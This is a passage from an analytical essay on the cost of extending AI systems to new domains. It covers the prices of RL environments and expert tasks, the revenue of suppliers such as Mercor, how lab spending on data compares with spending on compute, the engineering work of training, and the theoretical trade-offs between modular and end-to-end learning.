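Programming has an advantage because much of the material already exists. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which collects programming tasks from the public code site GitHub. It began with 450,000 proposed changes to software from 30,000 projects. Filters kept only the changes that the project's owners had accepted, that came with a good description of the problem and that included tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and software then ran the tests before and after the change. A task was valid only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the original changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

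Those tasks are by-product data. Programmers described the bugs, fixed them and wrote the tests for their own purposes, and the tests happen to make good graders. Few other professions produce work that comes with automatic checks, so in most fields somebody has to make the tasks. Kourabi and Patel write that engineers build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions, specify the scoring and sometimes do the grading. Their contracts typically last at least three months. At the start of 2026, people still wrote most rubrics, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

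### Prices and quality control

The prices below come from Barber and Denain, except for the price of a simple website, which comes from Kourabi and Patel.

| What the laboratory buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; in rare cases $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000, according to one informant |
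| A supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The tasks can easily cost more than the environment. An environment like the Excel copy might support hundreds of tasks. At $1,000 each, 200 tasks would cost $200,000, compared with $20,000 for a website. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent, but even 300 would have cost only about $6 million at $20,000 each.

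Experts' pay explains part of the price of a task. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October. That is about a hundred times the $3.85 an hour that Kandpal and Raffel assumed for writing web text, and at that rate the price of a $2,000 task covers five hours of work. Most people who do this work earn much less. ForkLog's *Office AI* (October 2025) cites the supplier Labelbox as saying that about 20% of its contractors earned more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned more than $120.

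Laboratories could save a good deal by sharing environments, because a non-exclusive environment costs only a quarter or a fifth as much as an exclusive one. But Kourabi and Patel found that most environment companies sell under exclusive contracts, so laboratories are probably paying for several near-identical copies of the same office software. Part of the cost of a new domain therefore comes from competition between laboratories, and would remain even if the domain were easy to learn.

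Money alone does not produce good tasks quickly. Barber and Denain's sources said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is difficult. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories worried about keeping contractors motivated and stopping them from having a language model do the job. People who can supervise such projects are scarce. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

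The best task writers need to know the profession and have a feel for what current models can almost do. They are not necessarily AI researchers, and one informant thought that a heavy user of AI coding tools might judge models' limits better than a researcher would. Those limits change with each new version of the model, so knowledge of them goes out of date.

### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

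A task that costs $1,000 sounds expensive until one looks at the computing time that a laboratory spends on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked out that cost for their company, Mechanize. They assumed that each attempt would soon produce 500,000 tokens, that a model would make 64 attempts, and that computing time was worth $15 per million tokens:

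500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per task per training run

Laboratories use a task in several experimental and final training runs. With five runs, the total is

$480 × 5 = $2,400 over the life of the task

The $15 is what xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the cost because a company that uses its processors for training gives up the chance to sell that output. The 500,000 tokens were their forecast for a year ahead. They put the average at the time at around 100,000 and cited evidence that it was growing fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens, training on a task costs $96 per run and $480 over five runs, so they advised that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient.

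They concluded that cheap tasks waste compute. Data and compute complement each other, so it makes little sense to run $2,400 worth of computation on a $100 task. They predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move from mass-produced tasks towards ones that full-time experts spend months on.

Mechanize sells such tasks, so it gains if laboratories believe this, but part of the argument holds up. Raising the price of a task from $100 to $500 raises the total cost from $2,500 to $2,900, or 16%, which is worthwhile if the model learns more than 16% more from the better task. A badly chosen task with a success rate of 0.1% wastes on average about $450 of the $480 in each run, by the formula for mixed results. But Erdil and colleagues don't establish that spending on tasks should roughly match spending on compute. That depends on how much quality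 improves with price, and they offer no measurements of it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with the direction of the argument but thought the numbers were too high. In the post and discussion of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he estimated that compute for a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. Mechanize's figures imply $7.50 per attempt. Greenblatt gave three reasons for the gap: laboratories also train on many smaller tasks, models do not use huge numbers of tokens on most of them, and customer prices can easily be three times the company's computing costs. Correcting for price alone would reduce $2,400 to $800. He accepted that the gap was smaller for the hardest software tasks.

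Greenblatt also expected total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on compute for reinforcement learning, and said a larger gap would not surprise him. Companies already have an industrial process for buying more compute, whereas spending on environments is hard to increase quickly without waste. Barber and Denain later heard accounts of quality control that support him on this point.

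Their price survey does not settle the disagreement over what individual tasks cost. Greenblatt thought Mechanize had overstated the average by perhaps ten times or more, which would mean a few hundred dollars at most. The usual range of $200 to $2,000, about five months into Mechanize's forecast year, includes Greenblatt's figure and just reaches the bottom of Mechanize's estimate. If Mechanize is right, each task will need more expert work as compute budgets grow, and extending a model to new fields will take more labour. Greenblatt expected better methods of making environments to reduce the labour needed for a given quality, just as better algorithms reduce the need for compute.

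### The market in 2026

The best financial data are for Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of this, or $559 million, came from companies that make AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the top customers.

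Gross revenue is everything customers paid, including what Mercor passes on to its contractors. A Chinese summary of the same report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), adds that contractors receive about two-thirds. On that basis, the experts earned around $410 million in the six months, and Mercor kept around $200 million as net revenue. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

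*Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports a much larger figure from the chief executive, who said annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $2 billion corresponds to about $167 million in June. Revenue averaged $102 million a month over the half-year, so the business was growing fast but had not earned $2 billion.

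An independent figure roughly agrees with these. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August. Over a year that would be about $1.5 billion, compared with the $1.3 billion expected from two-thirds of $2 billion. It is also only about $133 per person per day, so most contractors cannot have been working full days at a lawyer's rate. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), mentions more than five million experts in the company's network in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. On the August figures, fewer than one in a hundred of them was being paid on a given day.

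Figures for other suppliers are less reliable. Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that Surge, an older competitor, had annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion. They put the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, once among the largest suppliers, at more than $1.4 billion. Meta then absorbed most of Scale, and other laboratories largely stopped using it for fear that Meta would see what data they wanted. Some of Mercor's growth therefore probably came from work that moved from Scale. More than 35 companies specialised in environments, and most had fewer than 20 employees. One of them, Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million in April 2026, according to The Information.

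Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers. The estimate is third-hand, since *Forbes* got it from two entrepreneurs who said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also covers all kinds of data labelling. None of these figures can sensibly be added to Mercor's, because some cover calendar years while others are annualised from a single month, and the suppliers' revenue may already include the Chinese payments.

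The same article gives a rare indication of what the money buys. Mercor had specialists prepare 1,928 tasks and used them to post-train an open Chinese model, Qwen3.5. The model then solved 27% of a separate set of 480 tasks at the first attempt, up from 16%. Mercor did not publish the cost, but at the prices in Barber and Denain's survey the 1,928 tasks would be worth between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. The result was reported by Mercor itself, which sells such tasks. The gain of 11 percentage points is substantial for fewer than 2,000 examples, but the model still failed 73% of the test tasks at the first attempt.

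Mercor expects its market to spread beyond the laboratories, with model makers accounting for less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to the Chinese summary. Foody argues that an AI agent needs to know both how people generally do a job and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. If he is right, some of the cost of extension will recur with every customer as well as with every field. Investors heard this argument while Mercor was raising $750 million from them, and the forecast has yet to be tested against sales.

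### Data spending and compute spending

Laboratories spend far more on compute than on experts. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Mercor's gross revenue from all its customers in the same period was $614 million. Even if Anthropic had been its only customer, Anthropic would have spent only about 7% as much on Mercor as on compute and infrastructure.

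The comparison is rough in both directions. It leaves out Anthropic's other suppliers (Kourabi and Patel thought there were more than a dozen for environments alone) and the staff who build environments in-house. But the $8.9 billion also includes the cost of running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models. If research and training took the same share (60%) in early 2026, Mercor's entire revenue would equal about 11% of that spending.

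The proportions are similar in the laboratories' own plans. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Including the first half of the year, the total was about $19 billion over nine months, and $1 billion would be around 5% of that.

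OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, ForkLog reports. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. The planned $1 billion was about 6% of that. Judging by the figures in Barber and Denain, roughly $9.5 billion of the 2025 compute spending was for research and development, and the planned $1 billion was about 11% of that amount.

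Greenblatt's tenth compares environments with compute for reinforcement learning, which is only part of the research total used in these ratios. Neither company publishes that part, so although the ratios look close to a tenth, the share by his measure could be well above it. Expert labour can still matter when it is a small share of the budget, because a laboratory with too few good tasks cannot make up for the shortage by buying more processors.

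Some reports suggesting that spending on data is about to fall rely on an OpenAI forecast from 2024, before the boom in environments. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* (2026) states that OpenAI expected to pay $500 million for data "this year" and only $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, and raises the possibility that the company is switching to AI-generated data. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* gives the same $14 billion loss in 2026 and the same $340 million of cash spent in half a year, and places that half-year in 2024. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* (2024) lists the $500 million for data among that year's costs. Both The Decoder and TheWrap drew on documents that The Information had reported on in October 2024.

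A year later OpenAI instead forecast that its spending on experts and environments would grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion by 2030, according to ForkLog, which was also relaying The Information. The two forecasts may not cover the same things, since the 2024 figure for "data" could include licences from publishers, but the change from $200 million to $8 billion is too large for that to explain. Spending on compute was also growing quickly. By early 2026 OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training models that year and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

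## The engineering work behind a successful learned system

AI laboratories use only a small part of their research compute to train the models they release. They use most of the rest to find out how to train them. This search is part of the work described by the second premise, that end-to-end learning took a great deal of engineering as well as data. The amount of work is easy to show, but the conclusion that extending these systems to new domains is slow and costly depends on how much of that work people must repeat in each domain, which is harder to determine.

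### What "learned from data" leaves out

Before training, engineers choose an architecture, which is the layout of the network, and an objective, which is the number that training is meant to improve. For a language model, the objective is the probability it assigns to the correct next word. The table lists these choices and the other work in a project, with a rough judgement of whether each item must be redone for a new domain.

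| Work | Example | Needed again in a new domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an architecture and objective | A network that predicts the next word | Seldom if the task fits into text, sound or images; probably for something like touch |
| Cleaning and mixing data | Removing duplicates, or deciding how much of the training set should be computer code | Yes, if the domain has its own sources |
| Tuning | Setting how far each batch of examples shifts the weights | In part, since old settings are a good starting point |
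| Experiments | Testing a new idea on a small model, and usually dropping it | Seldom, when the idea is a general one |
| Distributed training | Splitting a run across thousands of processors and recovering when one breaks | No |
| Evaluation | Writing tests that catch the mistakes a customer would mind | Yes |
| Upkeep | Fixing the system when its inputs or the software around it change | Yes, for as long as anyone uses it |

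Deep Speech 2's move from English to Mandarin fits this pattern, since the network carried over and the recordings did not.

### Two complaints from the 2010s

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues, all at Google, warned that learned systems are quick to build but often run up "massive ongoing maintenance costs". "Technical debt" is programmers' name for shortcuts that save time at first but create more work later. Only a small fraction of the code in a working system does any learning. The rest collects and checks data, delivers predictions to users and watches for faults. The researchers suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which connects a general-purpose learning package to everything around it.

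Learned systems are also hard to change one piece at a time. If engineers remove one signal from a spam filter and retrain it, the filter will weigh all the other signals differently. Sculley and colleagues named this the CACE principle, for "changing anything changes everything". Other programs may depend on the filter's output without its owners knowing, and those programs can break when the filter improves. A news site that learns from clicks also influences its own training data, because readers can click only on the articles it shows them.

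In 2015 much of this upkeep had to be repeated for every product, because each product typically had its own model. Today one company can maintain a language model for thousands of customers, so the model's upkeep has largely become part of F, the one-off cost in the formula. But each customer still needs its own glue code to connect the model to its records, and has to retest everything when the supplier replaces the model, because instructions that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

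Irpan (2018) criticised the tuning that reinforcement learning requires in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. Irpan worked on reinforcement learning at Google and believed that it could succeed, but wrote that demonstrations of trained agents "hide all the blood, sweat, and tears that go into creating them". In one example, a beginner's exercise, a program learns to balance a pendulum upright. Irpan ran the program ten times with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's chance decisions. Seven runs succeeded and three failed, which counted as working by the standards of the field. Because of bugs, reaching that point had taken six weeks instead of the expected two or three.

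With such a failure rate, every experiment needs more runs. A failed run may mean that the idea is bad, that the code has a bug or that the seed was unlucky. If 30% of sound runs fail by chance, an engineer needs three failures in a row before bad luck becomes an unlikely explanation (0.3³, or about 3%). Comparing ten settings could then take 30 runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that the leading methods were highly sensitive to the seed and the settings, and that published results were often hard to reproduce.

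Irpan's title is no longer true. The agents of 2018 mostly started with no knowledge and had to find success by chance. Laboratories now apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from a large part of the web, so many of their first attempts are sensible. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. They scored 127 and 149 for general capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The method still needs careful preparation, but much of the care now goes into the tasks and graders, so more of the work is specific to a domain than when the algorithm was the main difficulty.

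### How much goes on experiments

Author lists give a first idea of how the effort has grown. Deep Speech 2 had 34 authors in 2015. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report names more than 500 contributors, and DeepSeek's V3 report names about 200, including people who labelled data or handled legal compliance. But they do not show how long anyone worked on the project, and spending on compute is easier to compare.

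Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It also estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced in the period.

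GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI's ranges for it were 40,000 to 100,000 processors, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per processor per hour. The middle of each range, on a multiplicative scale, gives

63,000 processors × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

All the final training runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion research budget. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The total is uncertain because the documents dated from September 2024 and relied on projections for the last quarter. Even using the top of all three ranges, the estimate for GPT-4.5 is $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the budget.

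Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI.

These shares measure spending rather than computation. Processors sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers look for bugs or restart failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. The rest of the money was not all spent on failed experiments, since some may have gone to generating artificial data used to train a released model.

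Anthropic's spending in 2026 looks similar. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, more than half of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The conversion that Denain and Wu used for the Chinese companies turns this into a price. Their processor performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it runs at a quarter of that speed and costs $2 an hour, the cost is

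10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $225 million

Anthropic uses different chips, and reinforcement learning uses processors less fully than pretraining does, so the true figure could be a few times higher or somewhat lower. Four such models in half a year would still have cost only about $900 million, out of more than $4.4 billion in research spending.

A company that already knows which ideas work can skip much of the search for them. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between 20 and 40 times less on research compute than OpenAI had in 2024. MiniMax also put a larger share of its compute into final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from. However, Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion. If followers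 do save most of the cost of the search, the field as a whole pays for each discovery roughly once, even though each laboratory tries to keep its discoveries secret.

### What the search buys

Partly because of this engineering work, newer methods reach the same result with less computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. As Epoch AI describes it, their framework places models on a single scale of capability and compares the trend with training compute. A statistical analysis then separates the improvement due to larger training runs from that due to better software. At sixfold a year, a level of capability that costs $100 million in computing today would cost about $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two.

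Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need. The figure in that title, under 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, applies to most of the year's Claude models but not all. In the discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, another reader points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

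"Algorithmic progress" in this sense includes better data, which may account for most of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so better data helped with both old and new recipes.

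One training collection from 2019 contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained programs to predict which pages would improve a model. So the people who write extraction and filtering software have contributed a good deal, although architectures attract more attention.

The factors of 12 and 3.7 multiply to a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is far below sixfold. One good reason for the difference is that Patel and Han measured only pretraining. Another is that their largest models used a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ operations in Kaplan's statement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson's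 hypothetical example is a design that saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Patel and Han note that much research on architectures has made large runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and that tests on small models don't measure this benefit. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, because they have room to learn from mediocre text too.

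Another measure of progress is pretraining loss, the cross-entropy that Hestness and colleagues used for text. Lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in nine months of 2026 (0.12) than in the four years before (0.09). The power laws that Hestness and colleagues found would suggest a gradual slowdown unless data and compute grew ever faster.

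Some of the bend may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, and notes that the test sample was small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. That change could make the early years look flatter than they were, but it came in 2024, so it cannot explain a bend in 2026.

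gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the line is steep because a backlog of ordinary human work took effect within a few months, when there was plenty of unused compute to apply it to, and the pace should drop again once the backlog is gone. This fits the timing well. Alternatively, AI systems, which now do a growing part of the research, may have raised the pace more lastingly. Data from several more models would help distinguish the two explanations, since the steep fall should continue only under the second.

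### Which gains reach every domain

Developers did not have to work separately on law, chemistry and accounting to achieve the recent fall in loss, whatever caused it. Pachocki acknowledges that AI developers use many techniques, but argues that these mostly harness "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. Improving that process benefits every field the data covers. According to Lorica, falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

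Such work belongs to F in the cost formula. It may also reduce every v, because a model that has learned more in pretraining should need fewer examples to learn a new profession. This engineering therefore confirms the second premise but weakens the third, that much of the data and engineering is specific to one domain. A laboratory could make each further domain cheaper by spending billions of dollars a year on general methods.

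Other organisations usually get these gains by using the finished model rather than by copying the training methods. If Davidson is right about scale, the newest methods would bring little benefit to a hospital that used them to train its own small model. It would do better to rent a large model trained with the same methods.

Data pipelines and graders carry over to new domains much less. A filter that finds good web pages is no use for scanned hospital records, which need their own software to read handwriting and remove patients' names. Engineers can reuse the program that runs a practice task and records the score, but they cannot use a grader built for pivot tables to check whether a contract protects the buyer.

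OpenAI's pretraining loss figures give some support to the argument from labour. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models became far more capable in that time, so nearly all the progress must have come from post-training, where developers add tasks and graders for particular fields. But developers also made general improvements to post-training in those years, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Pretraining loss is measured before post-training begins, so it cannot show how much of the progress came from these general improvements and how much from additional tasks.

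General progress also changes what makes a new domain expensive. Suppose that adapting a model to insurance claims takes $1 million of computing and $1 million of expert work. If computing becomes six times as efficient in a year and nothing else changes, the computing will cost about $170,000 and the experts will still cost $1 million. The total falls by 42%, while the experts' share of it rises from half to 86%. Even if computing were free, the project would still cost $1 million. Savings beyond that would have to come from needing fewer expert-made tasks or from having AI systems make them.

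## Why systems built from modules need less data, and where they still compete

Engineers can reduce the number of examples a system needs by dividing its task into parts. Suppose a parcel's delivery time depends on the route, the vehicle and the weather, and each of these has ten possible values. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, so a learner that treats each as a separate case needs at least 1,000 examples. A learner that is built to add the three effects together can study them one at a time, with ten examples each, and needs only 30. In general, k factors with m values each require m^k examples when learned together and m × k when learned separately, so six factors with ten values each require a million examples together and 60 separately.

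The saving depends on knowing that the effects can be added together. If one kind of van gets stuck in snow, the sum will be wrong for that van in snow. More examples won't fix this, because the system has nowhere to store the exception. An engineer who suspects the problem can have the system learn vehicle and weather together and route separately, which takes 100 + 10 = 110 examples. Modules therefore replace some of the data with a person's knowledge of which factors do not interact. The 1,000 examples for end-to-end learning are a worst case, since a neural network can usually apply some of what it learns from the combinations it has seen to those it has not.

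### Examples that show the steps

Recent theory describes a similar saving for tasks that take many steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyses models that apply one learned rule T times in a row, much as a language model writes out its reasoning word by word. If the training examples show every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. If they show only the final answer, the number can grow in proportion to T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) states the bound for learning from final answers, which holds for the hardest rules of a given complexity:

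n ≥ constant × (dT + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here n is the number of examples, d is the complexity of the rule, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance that training fails to reach that rate. When T is large, a task with ten times as many steps can need about ten times as many examples.

The reverse can also happen. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules in which the answer after two steps is the same whichever rule is correct. Predicting that answer therefore requires no examples, although learning the rule can require arbitrarily many.

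Fewer examples do not always mean less labour, because somebody has to write down the steps. A mathematician who is working through a proof anyway can record the steps with little extra effort. A translator produces only the finished sentence, so a developer who wants the steps has to pay someone to write them down.

### Modules and very rare failures

The best-known theoretical case for modules comes from research on self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, considered systems that must almost never fail. Both worked at Mobileye, which sells carmakers driving systems built from modules.

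Suppose engineers will accept a failure rate of ε. They can measure an end-to-end system's failure rate only by running the whole system. To tell a system that fails at rate ε from one that fails twice as often, they have to see failures, and even the worse system fails on average only once in 1/(2ε) examples. Validation alone therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expected training to take several orders of magnitude more.

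A modular system can escape this limit if an accident requires several things to go wrong at once. For example, the camera module must miss a vehicle, the radar module must miss it too, and the vehicle must be in a dangerous position. If z₁ to z_T are the events that have to coincide, then

P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where c measures how far the events are from being independent. Given that the earlier events have happened, each further event may be at most c times as likely as usual. In the paper's example there are three events, each with a probability of about one in a million, and c is 1.1. The probability of an accident is then at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

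Engineers can check the three probabilities separately with a moderate amount of data. If none of the T events occurs in m random examples, each has a probability of at most 4 ln(T/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. For three events, 95% confidence and a limit of one in a million, this gives

m = 4 × ln(3/0.05) × 1,000,000 ≈ 16 million examples

A direct test of the whole system would take around 10¹⁸. The saving grows exponentially with the number of events that must coincide.

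The result depends heavily on c, which is hard to measure. Suppose the camera and radar modules each miss one vehicle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both modules miss the same vehicle once in 100 million. But if both tend to miss overturned lorries, the radar might miss 1% of the vehicles that the camera misses. Then c is 100, and both miss one vehicle in a million. If c is close to 1, engineers would expect only about one joint miss in every 10,000 camera misses. To confirm this, they would need about that many camera misses, and collecting them would take 100 million vehicles, as much data as a direct test of the two modules together.

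Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their assumption with reasons instead of measurements. They argue that a car in a dangerous position is close and therefore easier to detect, and that unusual vehicles are more likely to be at the side of the road than immediately ahead. These reasons are sensible, but they come from human knowledge about driving, and another domain would need its own reasons.

Their bound for the complete system also includes the probability of an accident when every module has worked. They give a sudden tyre explosion as an example and assume such events are rare enough to ignore. The same term covers any hazard the engineers forgot when they divided up the task. It again takes about 1/ε examples to measure how often that happens.

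### Training many parts at once

Modules can save training time as well as data. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) tested how hard it is to train several modules together. Each module was a tiny network that had to copy one of ten symbols from its input to its output through a bottleneck of four units. A single module learned this easily. When Glasmachers stacked modules and trained the whole stack, each additional module made training take roughly ten times as long. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion training steps.

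Each module's training signal passes through all the others, so it carries almost no useful information while they are still random. More data could not have helped, because the training set already contained all ten possible inputs. On these numbers, training four modules jointly takes about a thousand times as long as training one, while training them separately would take about four times as long.

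In another experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves across a small board. One module learned to predict the result of each move and another learned to choose moves. Joint training worked in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned without difficulty when Glasmachers trained it separately.

Glasmachers admitted that the problems were "somewhat contrived", and engineers have since trained much deeper networks end to end, including large language models. He also expected, more broadly, that end-to-end training would not remain the only way to train networks. That expectation has held up better, since developers train language models in stages.

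### Ng's rule

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, Ng (2018) advises those choosing between the two designs that end-to-end learning tends to do well when there is plenty of labelled data for "both ends", meaning many inputs paired with their final outputs. Without such pairs, he says, engineers should approach it "with great caution".

A turnstile that recognises employees, for example, has to handle people approaching from different directions and distances, and few companies have many labelled pictures of employees doing so. But there are large collections of photographs that mark where the face is, and of close-up faces labelled with identities. A system that first finds the face and then compares it with the staff photographs can use both collections, so its engineers do not need much data from turnstiles.

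Ng also explained why the advantage fades as data accumulates. Phonemes are "an invention of linguists" and only approximate the sounds of speech. A recogniser that uses them starts with useful knowledge, but the approximation limits how good it can become. The invented figures below combine this limit with the power law that Hestness and colleagues measured for speech, under which ten times the data halves the error. In this example, hand-built stages give the recogniser a better start but leave 6% of errors that no amount of data removes.

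| Transcribed speech | Errors, end-to-end | Errors, with hand-built stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 30% | 18% |
| 1,000 hours | 15% | 12% |
| 10,000 hours | 7.5% | 9% |
| 100,000 hours | 3.8% | 7.5% |

The lines cross at about 3,800 hours of recordings. The hand-built stages would give better results for a language with 500 hours, but worse results for English, which has far more. Pretraining moves the crossing point because a pretrained network, like the hand-built stages, starts with useful knowledge.

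### What modules cost

Errors accumulate when modules work in sequence. If three stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

of cases. The figure would be 85% if the stages never failed on the same input, and 95% if they always did. With ten independent stages it falls to 60%. The modules in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's calculation are different because they back each other up, so an accident requires all of them to fail. In a chain, one failure can be enough.

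A chain can do better than the multiplication suggests if a later stage corrects earlier mistakes. A translation program that receives "the patient was given a does of morphine" can correct "does" to "dose". But it cannot recover information that the interface has removed, such as whether the speaker was joking, which a transcript does not record.

Training modules separately may also optimise them for slightly the wrong goal. Engineers usually train a speech recogniser to get as many words right as possible, so losing "the" counts as much as losing "not", even though losing "not" is much worse for translation. End-to-end training would correct this imbalance, because it trains every part using the final translation.

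Modules also take engineering work, as Jang's example of the robot spreading jam showed. The premise is that modular systems do well where data or engineering effort is scarce. The theory supports the part about data, but modules save engineering effort mainly when engineers can use ready-made ones.

### Speech translation

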